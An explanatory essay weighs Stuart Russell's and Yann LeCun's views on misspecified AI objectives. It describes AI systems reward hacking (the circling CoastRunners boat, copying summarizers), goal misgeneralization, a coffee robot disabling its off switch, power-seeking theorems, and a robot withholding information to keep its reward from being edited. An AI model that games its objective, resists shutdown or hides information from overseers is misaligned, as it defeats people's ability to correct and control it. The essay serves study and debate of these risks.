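# Misspecified AI objectives: structural flaw or correctable design error?

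## What is a misspecified objective, and what is the dispute about?

Most AI systems work by optimization. Designers choose a quantity, called the objective, and a computer searches for behavior that makes it as large or as small as possible. A chess program's objective may be the result of the game, and a video recommender's may be the number of clicks. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the designers or users want, so that a system can score well on the objective while serving them badly. Computer scientists disagree about how fundamental this problem is. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the mistake is giving machines fixed objectives at all, and that it will do more damage as machines improve. Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist when the two debated this publicly in 2019, sees a bad objective as the kind of design error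 that engineers make and fix in every new technology.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what has become a stock illustration of a misspecified objective. Its researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, but the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them each time, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

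In this example, the true objective is what the researchers wanted, a well-run race. An objective can be the true one even if nobody can write it down. The score is the proxy, the objective the program was given instead. The program learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards, and researchers in that field call the objective a reward function. A policy is the rule a program uses to choose its action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy until it collects more reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective.

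The usual mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a typical version. It has a set of states (where every boat and target is), a set of actions (steer left, speed up), the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting state, a reward r for every state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

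r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A second reward function, r*, over the same states represents the true objective. The machine maximizes the return computed from its own reward function, r, but people judge the outcome by the return computed from r*.

A toy version of the race, with invented numbers, shows that the boat can circle without anything malfunctioning. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth one point each, after which the race ends. Finishing then returns at most 30. Suppose also that a lap of the lagoon takes ten steps and yields three points at its start. With discount factor γ, circling forever returns 3 + 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + …, which sums to 3/(1 − γ¹⁰). That is about 31 when γ = 0.99 and about 301 when γ = 0.999. Circling is therefore the optimal policy under this reward, and longer training would only make the program settle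 on it more reliably. DeepMind (2020) gave the same diagnosis of the real case: designers often add rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and in CoastRunners those rewards changed which policy was optimal. The layout of the course also mattered. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, that the program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. So nobody can tell whether a reward function is safe by reading it alone.

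Designers have reasons to use a proxy even when they know the true objective exactly. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily check whether a player has won, but wins are so rare that a program rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the running score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters. In other cases, the true objective is impractical to measure at every step or too vague to state.

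Language models get their objectives in much the same way. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r*(x, y) for the real worth of answer y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) for the score it receives, and they call the difference the proxy gap. They define the score as a misspecified proxy whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. A score that was always twice the true value would leave a gap but do no harm, because it would still rank answers correctly. If the score instead rises with length or flattery, it will do harm once a model has trained on it hard enough.

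### Bugs, incompetence and wrong lessons

Some AI failures come from coding bugs rather than wrong objectives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reports an early attempt to train language models on human judgments, describes both a bug and a misspecification. The bug arose when the researchers reorganized their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce whatever the raters liked least. The same mistake also reversed a term that keeps output close to ordinary language, and because both were reversed, the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

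In the paper's summarization experiments, the code worked as intended, but the result still surprised the researchers. The models mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time on one dataset and 98 percent of the time on a set of news articles. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers concluded that the raters had evaluated a different quality from the one the model was meant to learn. A careful reading of the code would have revealed the reversed sign but not the copying, because the code matched the design.

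The boundary is blurred in some cases. In Minecraft, a click in the recipe book can make an item appear in the player's inventory without the player crafting it. Dharna and colleagues describe a program, trained by OpenAI to craft items, that collected its reward this way and then had no working table on which to make the next tool. One can call that either a glitch in the game or a reward based on the wrong thing.

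Incompetence is easier to distinguish from a misspecified objective. A boat that hits the first pier does badly in both the score and the race, and more training fixes the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls an objective wrong if maximizing it leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. The circling boat's failure meets that criterion, unlike the crashing boat's.

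Goal misgeneralization is the hardest of these to recognize because it looks just like misspecification from outside. In both cases the system competently pursues an end that nobody chose, but in goal misgeneralization the objective was right and the system learned something else from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a program had to run through a game level, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing in the rewards favored the intended rule. Varying the coin's position during training helped, but no improvement to the reward function could have.

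*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal in a single system. The program had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. A program that stood still would have scored about zero, so skill made the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better prediction of the world, which normally reduces blunders, can increase the damage when a system plans toward the wrong goal.

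A boat could fail in this way as well. Suppose its designers had rewarded only finishing, but every training course happened to bend right. A boat that had learned to keep turning right would circle on a straight course, even though its objective was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

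### Midas, Wiener and the cleaning robot

The worry about misspecified objectives is far older than machine learning. In Greek legend, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the idea to automatic machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" when a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is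 complete. An off switch alone is not enough, because operators also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because no signals arrive about where the limbs are.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into a research program, and it contains both views in the later dispute. Amodei and colleagues classed wrong objectives as a source of accidents, alongside careless training and other implementation errors, and thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligent machines. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase in its way when rewarded for speed, and closes its eyes when rewarded for seeing no mess. They considered the objection that such cases only show "failures in competence by individual designers", and answered that these cases have general causes, such as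 the robot never seeing more than part of the office. Yet they also granted that developers of relatively simple systems can correct the faults as they go, without much harm. They expected this to become harder with more complicated rewards and with agents that act over longer periods.

### Three claims

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador opened the 2019 exchange with an article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). Russell and others replied on Facebook, and a transcript survives under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The participants often talk past one another, in large part because the case for alarm is made up of three claims that people tend to assert or deny together:

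1. A gap between the proxy and the true objective always remains.
2. Strong optimization turns the gap into serious harm.
3. People cannot notice and correct the harm in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of an argument like this does not automatically support the whole argument.

The boat race is weaker evidence for a permanent gap than its fame suggests, because the designers could have given points for finishing. But a reward for finishing first still would not penalize ramming the other boats. Amodei and colleagues make the same point with the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but a robot might damage many other things in the room, and an objective that omits them treats them as worth nothing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a formal result in the same direction.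 If a system may adopt any policy, including partly random ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can rule out reward hacking only if one of them is constant. LeCun grants much of this. In the Facebook debate, he agreed that designing good objectives is hard, that incentives in society are themselves proxies, and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of them.

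A misspecified objective does not necessarily lead to serious harm. Marklund and colleagues object that theoretical work on misspecification typically measures how far a system falls short of the best possible result, since a system can fall well short and still be useful. They propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. A system that does worse than this is detrimental, but that includes a robot that breaks a vase, which is hardly a catastrophe. To identify catastrophes, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure how close the system has brought outcomes to it. By these standards, the boat raced poorly but did no harm. LeCun expects real mistakes with AI, as with the early jetliners that lost wings, but denies that there is a high risk of accidentally building a threat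 to humanity's existence. He argues that anyone competent to build such powerful machines would also put safeguards into their objectives.

On the third claim, LeCun argues that engineers must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He expects this to be much easier with machines than with people or corporations, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, was less sure. He wrote that more capable agents find it easier to exploit a misalignment, and that each misalignment does more harm as their power grows, which leaves less time and warning to react. The dispute here is over Wiener's condition, and the boat example has no bearing on it, because the designers could watch the boat circle and nothing depended on how soon they stopped it.

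Once the claims are separated, "inevitable" and "correctable" no longer contradict each other. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of reducing rich human aims to simple scores and then optimizing hard. Someone can accept that and still hold, with LeCun, that people will catch each harmful case and fix it. A proof that every proxy is imperfect therefore does not refute LeCun, and a long list of repaired objectives does not refute the claim that there is a gap between proxies and human aims, because each repair replaces one proxy with another.

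LeCun said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective, cannot be modified, and is powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that people can fix the problem, but that Russell was not, because human survival was at stake.

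## Why does Stuart Russell locate the flaw in the method itself?

Russell will not rely on repairs because he thinks the usual way of building AI keeps producing misspecified objectives. In 2019 he told his opponents that they could look up the method he rejects in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. He made his case for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) and more briefly in articles before and after it. He argues from four premises: designers give machines fixed objectives, those objectives omit things that people care about, optimization tends to push whatever is missing to an extreme, and the damage grows as machines become more capable.

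### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces AI's idea of intelligence to philosophy and economics. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. Later thinkers added probabilities and a numerical scale of value. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. AI's founders applied this idea to machines, defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Designers give the machine an objective and leave it to find the means.

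Russell calls the practice of building machines to optimize objectives that people give them the standard model. A route planner gets a destination and a cost for each road, and a reinforcement learner gets a reward function. The model extends well beyond AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize expected losses and economists maximize welfare or profit.

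Russell argues that a good definition of intelligence for people is a bad one for machines, because people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, while machines are supposed to pursue ours. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell also criticized researchers for treating the utility function as something that comes from outside, which lets them blame the function when a system makes a terrible decision and still call the system excellent. We wouldn't accept that excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

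Russell accepts the standard model where designers can completely and correctly specify the relevant objectives for everything the machine can affect. Go qualifies, because the rules define winning and the program can only place stones on a board. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that the model is an engineering mistake outside such settings, because it works only if people specify objectives perfectly.

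### Why objectives come out incomplete

Even the objective of a taxi ride is hard to specify. A passenger who asks for the airport does not want to get there no matter what. If an earthquake brings down the bridge, a human driver knows not to take a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the flight has left. The right speed and level of caution also depend on the passenger and the day.

Russell argues that adding missing conditions as they come to light is not enough. His example, also from the conversation with Carroll, is a machine whose only objective is to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The simplest solution is to get rid of the people who emit it. If its owners forbid killing, the machine runs a social media campaign for decades that persuades everyone to stop having children. The next revision fails in some other way. Critics often ask Russell for a concrete scenario,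 and he replies that they can always make a rule against any scenario he describes, which leaves the ones nobody has described.

The story is an illustration and proves little, since Russell invented both the machine and its solutions. It also assumes that people fail to notice a campaign lasting decades, or cannot stop it. But it shows why a prohibition may not be enough. Forbidding one route to an objective leaves every other route open to a machine that is still pursuing that objective.

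In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said there was "no hope" of working out the right value function offline, before the machine goes to work. He points out that philosophers and development economists have written long lists of human needs, but none mentions what color people want the sky to be, because nobody has been able to change it. A machine that could change the color would need information about that preference. People also cannot always report their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, which some people adore and others cannot bear to be near, so he does not know which group he belongs to. Preferences also change over a lifetime, and a machine may influence the change.

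This is a good argument against finalizing an objective in advance, but a weaker one against objectives that are good enough for a particular job. LeCun can accept it, since he does not expect the first version of an objective to be final. Both men want information about human preferences to keep arriving after a machine starts work. LeCun would have people revise the objective, while Russell would have the machine treat its objective as uncertain and learn about it from human behavior.

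Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, offers a more radical version, which also counts against Russell's remedy. It combines three philosophical problems:

- David Hume observed that facts alone never establish what ought to be. A person may choose one answer over another from conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same.
- Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, no single score can rank all outcomes correctly.
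- AI changes the world for which people wrote its values. "Consent" may mean explicit approval when designers train an assistant, but users may later approve things only because the assistant has built up an emotional bond with them.

Building a machine to be uncertain about a person's utility function still means assuming that the person has one, which is false on Berlin's view. Spizzirri accepts that current methods make systems more helpful and less harmful, and claims only that they cannot keep a system's values sound as it gains new capabilities and meets unfamiliar conditions. That leaves room for a modest reply, which Russell gave when Carroll asked about incoherent preferences. He said that no machine can satisfy someone with circular preferences among pizzas, but it can make sure the person gets some pizza instead of starving. Avoiding catastrophe may require only comparisons as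 easy as the one between pizza and starvation.

### What happens to the missing variables

An incomplete objective can cause harm because a machine may change things the objective leaves out. Russell (2014) explained in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

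For example, suppose a program controls a dam and divides 10 units of water, sending x units to farms and y units to a river. Its objective counts only crops, which increase with x, so it chooses x = 10 and y = 0, and the river runs dry. Suppose the true objective is √x + √y, so that each additional unit of water to either one adds less value than the one before. An even split would score about 4.47, while the program's choice scores about 3.16, the lowest possible score.

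The program harms the river because the farms use the same water. If the river had a separate source, the program would gain nothing by changing it, and y could take any value. Russell's "often" is therefore important, because the premise requires a trade-off between what the objective counts and what it omits. Such trade-offs are common, since most activities draw on the same money, energy, land and time, but determining exactly when they lead to harm requires a theorem.

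AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes more of the same comment, in which Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and acquire resources because doing so helps with its task. This would put people's ability to switch it off at risk.

### Fetching the coffee

In Russell's coffee example, a robot in a Markov decision process receives reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 percent, the robot's expected return is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1.00 if it presses it. The optimal policy is therefore to press, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any hostility to people. Russell added that this holds however small the chance is. At one in a million, pressing gains only 0.000001,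 but the reward includes no penalty for pressing.

That conclusion depends on pressing the button having no downside. Suppose it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.98. Pressing then returns 0.98 for every 0.99 the robot would get by leaving the button alone, so the optimal policy ignores the button. Zador raised a more realistic downside. A robot that attacks people risks retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. If retaliation creates a 5 percent chance of losing the coffee, pressing returns 0.95, and the robot again does better to leave the human alone.

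Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing people would almost never be optimal. He said that one could answer 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, but that this is hardly the natural solution.

Russell replied that he had made a claim about one decision problem, and that changing the problem does not make the claim false. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Russell is more convincing here, because the force field earns the robot 1.00, the same as disabling the human. Zador has shown that the robot has no special reason to kill, but people still cannot switch it off. Zador's point about retaliation is stronger. However, the threat of retaliation protects people only while attacking poses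 a greater risk to the robot than being switched off does, and a more capable robot might find a safer way to attack.

LeCun replied that no competent designer would omit a safeguard. A penalty of 5 for disabling a person would reduce the return from pressing the button to −4, but it would not address the force field, which a designer would have to think of separately.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, an October 2019 essay responding to the debate, raises a different objection. It argues that the example seems persuasive because readers picture two machines at once. One is a simple coffee cart, for which disabling a human is no different from pressing a button. It is about as dangerous as other industrial machinery. The other machine understands English and works out, without special programming, whose coffee to fetch, how much, and that a downloaded photograph of a cup will not do. It would be odd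 if this machine failed to understand that the request did not permit killing anyone.

One commenter answered that the second machine's objective is some proxy for satisfying requests, not coffee, and that such a machine might fetch coffee perfectly while also breeding creatures whose requests are easier to satisfy. That is a coherent possibility, but it is no longer what Russell called a simple mathematical observation. The coffee calculation shows that resistance to shutdown can follow from an innocent objective, but not how a general-purpose assistant would behave.

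### How typical is the coffee robot?

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove a general result on this subject at the time of the debate, thought both sides had missed the central question. Whether seeking power is optimal depends on the environment as well as the objective. He thought they should therefore have fixed an environment, stated which objectives a machine might plausibly have, and asked how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal, or that training would produce it.

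*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and colleagues, gives part of the answer. The idea behind its theorem is counting. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 18, so three times as many objectives favor staying on. The theorem extends this reasoning to Markov decision processes with suitable symmetries, where most ways of rearranging the rewards among outcomes favor actions that keep more options open. Many environments in which a machine can be destroyed or shut down have these symmetries.

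In a different environment, most objectives can favor accepting shutdown instead. This happens, for example, if resisting leads to a single locked room, while accepting leads to repairs and then a choice of three jobs.

The theorem supports Russell on one point, that a machine needs no built-in drive for survival or dominance to resist being switched off. It does not show that real systems will resist. Designers do not assign rewards at random, and LeCun claims they will choose from the safer minority of reward functions. "Power" here means having options, which covers charging a battery as well as disabling a human. The theorem also describes optimal policies, and trained policies may be far from optimal. Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as a system's goal, because rewards adjust the network during training and the network may then pursue something else.

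### Corporations as optimizers

Russell's main real-world evidence comes from companies. He compares a corporation to a profit-maximizing machine with replaceable human parts, an idea he credits to the inventor Danny Hillis. In the Facebook debate, Russell said that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. He meant this as a counterexample to LeCun's claim that people would have to design an existential threat deliberately, since nobody created corporations in order to damage the climate.

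Economists call such damage an externality, meaning a cost that falls on others and so does not appear in the decision-maker's accounts. Russell says this is essentially his point about things that an objective omits. He also says some externalities are easier to correct than others. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful. They have no comparable way to measure how much a recommendation system has changed someone's beliefs, so Russell advises against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people.

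LeCun draws the opposite lesson from corporations. He argues that societies have long used laws to correct corporate objectives, though he grants that this sometimes fails. The climate case does not settle the matter. Economists have long known how to supply the missing term by putting a price on carbon, but governments have struggled to impose one on powerful companies. The example is therefore better evidence about whether people can correct a bad objective than about whether they can write a good one.

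The two problems arise together when a company profits from its AI. Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that companies face strong pressure not to change an algorithm that earns a great deal of money. Even a successful change would not answer his objection. When LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop maximizing clicks, Russell replied that the company had evidently started with the wrong objective and was presumably now optimizing another fixed one.

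### Why capability is supposed to make it worse

Russell says AI researchers took so long to worry about objectives because their systems were weak, mostly worked on toy problems in laboratories, and had off switches. He expects neither weakness nor the switch to protect people from a highly capable machine. He told Carroll that planning to turn such a machine off if something goes wrong is like planning to beat the Go program AlphaGo by playing a better move.

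Social media feeds are his example of the transition. A feed can maximize clicks over the long run by finding items a user likes, or by showing a sequence of items that gradually turns the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Current algorithms represent a person only as a history of clicks. One with a model of human psychology could manipulate people more effectively, so, as Russell put it to the World Economic Forum, "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". He said that his group's mathematical models produce this manipulation, but that the data from real platforms are only suggestive because companies keep most of them private.

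This is the least secure of the four premises. In *If We Succeed*, Russell wrote that the standard model makes a loss of control to machines "almost inevitable". Yet in the earlier essay for Edge, he conceded that researchers did not yet understand how much better decision-making increases the danger from small errors in a machine's values. The premises explain why greater capability could turn an omission into serious harm, but not how quickly this would happen or how large the omission would have to be. If the harm grows slowly enough, repeated testing and fixing might keep up with it.

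By 2026 Russell was pressing for the burden of proof to fall on developers. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he accused governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (AFP, in Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he had said that companies building superintelligent or general-purpose AI should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He admitted that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. That weakens LeCun's comparison with early jetliners, whose engineers knew what counted as a failure. It is also a problem for Russell's proposal, because developers cannot prove that a system is safe until someone defines "safe".

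## Why do Yann LeCun and other engineers see an ordinary design error?

LeCun does not expect engineers to prove a new kind of machine safe before they build it. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compared future AI mistakes to jetliners that lost wings, early cars without seat belts, and roads without speed limits. In October 2026, he said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

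In these examples, stronger wings prevent accidents, seat belts make them less deadly, and speed limits restrict drivers. For AI, LeCun would similarly combine different remedies. He would put safeguards into a machine's objective, change the objective when the machine misbehaves, and have other machines ready to stop it. He called these escalating solutions, so a critic has to show that they could all fail together, not just that one of them could fail.

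### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun compared Russell's coffee robot to a car without brakes. Such a car would kill people, but he saw no reason anyone would build one. He thought Russell's worry belonged to a fantasy world where engineers are clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them crude objectives with no safeguards. He added that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it delivers the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off. That argument works for errands but not for systems that run continuously, such as those that recommend videos or run a power grid.

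LeCun's claim that competent designers would not make this mistake is about people as much as machines. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that an objective needs too many caveats for designers to add each one, and that there is strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell's counterexample was Facebook's pursuit of clicks, on a platform that he called not very smart but very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed bad side effects and acted on them. He had retreated to the claim that designers would correct the mistake, which is easier to defend but makes his argument depend on the correction.

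### Editing the machine

LeCun expects machines to be much easier to correct than people. Nobody can rewrite a person's basic drives, so societies discourage theft by threatening punishment, but the threat doesn't deter a thief who is sure of escaping. With a machine, LeCun argues, engineers can change the objective itself, so that theft counts as a loss even when nobody is watching. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it good behavior without reprogramming it.

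This is his best argument, but it assumes that editing the objective changes what the machine pursues. That assumption is reasonable for a program that consults a written objective whenever it acts, as in the architecture LeCun has since proposed, but less safe for a network shaped by training. The game-playing program that ran past the coin had a correct reward function, so its engineers could not have found the fault by reading or editing that function.

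A capable machine might also interfere with an edit to its objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot that predicts people will rewrite its reward and withholds information from them to preserve the current one. The robot need not be attached to its objective to do this, because an edit that makes it fetch less coffee scores badly under its current reward, just as being switched off does.

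### Machines that police machines

If the safeguards failed, LeCun would rely on force. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person despite having almost no intelligence. He also claimed that a second machine, built only to neutralize the faulty one, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He compared these defenders to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

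Someone has to specify the police machine's objective too. The machine must recognize rogue machines, including those that haven't yet done anything obviously wrong, and leave useful ones alone. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the defenders would be armed and could be misaligned themselves. The condition about computing resources also matters, because a defender may have fewer than a machine that has been acquiring them.

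Bengio then asked about AI systems clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, and he compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces, say, fake photographs, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. Bengio, who helped invent the method, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator ends up producing one kind of output that the discriminator happens to accept. A supervising machine is therefore also a proxy, and it has to keep improving as long as the machine it supervises does.

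### Four points of possible agreement

Near the end of the debate, LeCun listed four things that he thought both sides might accept:

0. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.
1. Objectives must therefore be open to change.
2. People must change them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
3. People should have an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as they bring up children, instead of by programming.

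Point 0 is close to Russell's own premise that objectives come out incomplete. The problem is point 2, because a bad effect has to emerge before anyone corrects it. Suppose a machine is about to drain a lake that its objective does not mention. Under LeCun's plan, people would add the lake to the objective after seeing what happened. Russell would have the machine leave the lake alone because it does not know what the lake is worth to them. The difference matters a great deal if the damage is permanent, but hardly at all for a flooded basement or a clickbait headline.

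Bengio attributed the dispute partly to disagreement over how much risk is acceptable. His figure of a 99.9 percent chance of success leaves a 0.1 percent chance of failure. If failure would kill eight billion people, that amounts to eight million expected deaths. If the same chance applied separately to each of 100 powerful systems, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, so someone could accept the risk once and still refuse to take it repeatedly.

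However, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried about extinction "at all", not that he tolerates a small risk of it. If so, he and Russell disagree mainly about how large the risk is, and agreeing on how much risk is acceptable would not resolve their disagreement.

Bengio has changed his view since 2019, when he thought it reasonable to expect that people would handle misaligned values, though he was unsure they could. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he writes that he had long minimized his colleagues' warnings and told himself that others would find fixes in time. He could no longer believe this when ChatGPT came out. He blames his earlier view on motivated reasoning, while LeCun blames the fears of some AI lab employees on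 paranoia. Neither explanation is evidence about whether people can correct a machine's objective.

### What holds a contract together

LeCun says that humanity has been fixing misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and societies use laws to guide the behavior of adults, companies and governments. He counts contracts, regulations and penalties as society's objective function, which people have to keep modifying as they find loopholes.

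Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, had made a similar comparison the year before, but concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument starts from what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the person who hired it, but in practice people cannot write one. They fail to foresee some situations, others would cost too much to cover, and a court cannot verify some of what they care about. Even a simple order for peas omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. AI designers face similar obstacles. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some cases are plain drafting errors, but think these are the less interesting ones. *Societal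 Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

LeCun can agree with all of this, since he expects objectives to need revision. Contract theory gives him some support, because people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list repeated revision of rewards as the AI equivalent.

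They object to the legal comparison because of what happens between revisions. They return to the robot that moves boxes and knocks over a vase because its reward does not mention vases. Suppose a person takes the same job under a contract that pays by the box and also doesn't mention vases. The person walks around the vase, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. Everyone involved knows this without writing it down. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Courts and social norms supply them, so a human contract includes much more than its text.

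An engineer could add the vase to the robot's objective, as LeCun recommends, but the right penalty for breaking it depends on the situation. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per box and can move 10 boxes in time by going straight through the vase, or 8 by going around it. With a penalty of 20 for breaking the vase, going through scores −10 and going around scores 8, so the robot goes around. Now suppose the boxes contain urgent medical supplies and each is really worth 50. Going around means delivering two fewer boxes, a loss of 100, to save a vase worth 20. The robot still goes around because its objective values each box at 1, so the penalty that fixed the first case causes an error in this one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add a harder case, in which the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

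Adding terms to an objective can also make an agent worse at whatever the terms leave out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because the reward draws effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A self-driving car could similarly neglect courtesy to other drivers if its reward tracks speed precisely but courtesy poorly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to weaken the reward for speed, or leave out some easily measured goals.

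The history of law is therefore weaker evidence for LeCun than it first appears. Legislatures do revise rules, but the rules work in the meantime because people interpret them sensibly and face consequences when they do not. A machine with an editable objective can be revised too, but it lacks that sensible interpretation and those consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult human norms as a worker does. They consider writing the norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. In the debate, Bengio similarly hoped that machines with learned values would cope better with unforeseen cases than machines with hard rules. He also wanted governments to penalize companies for harming the common good even when they break no explicit law.

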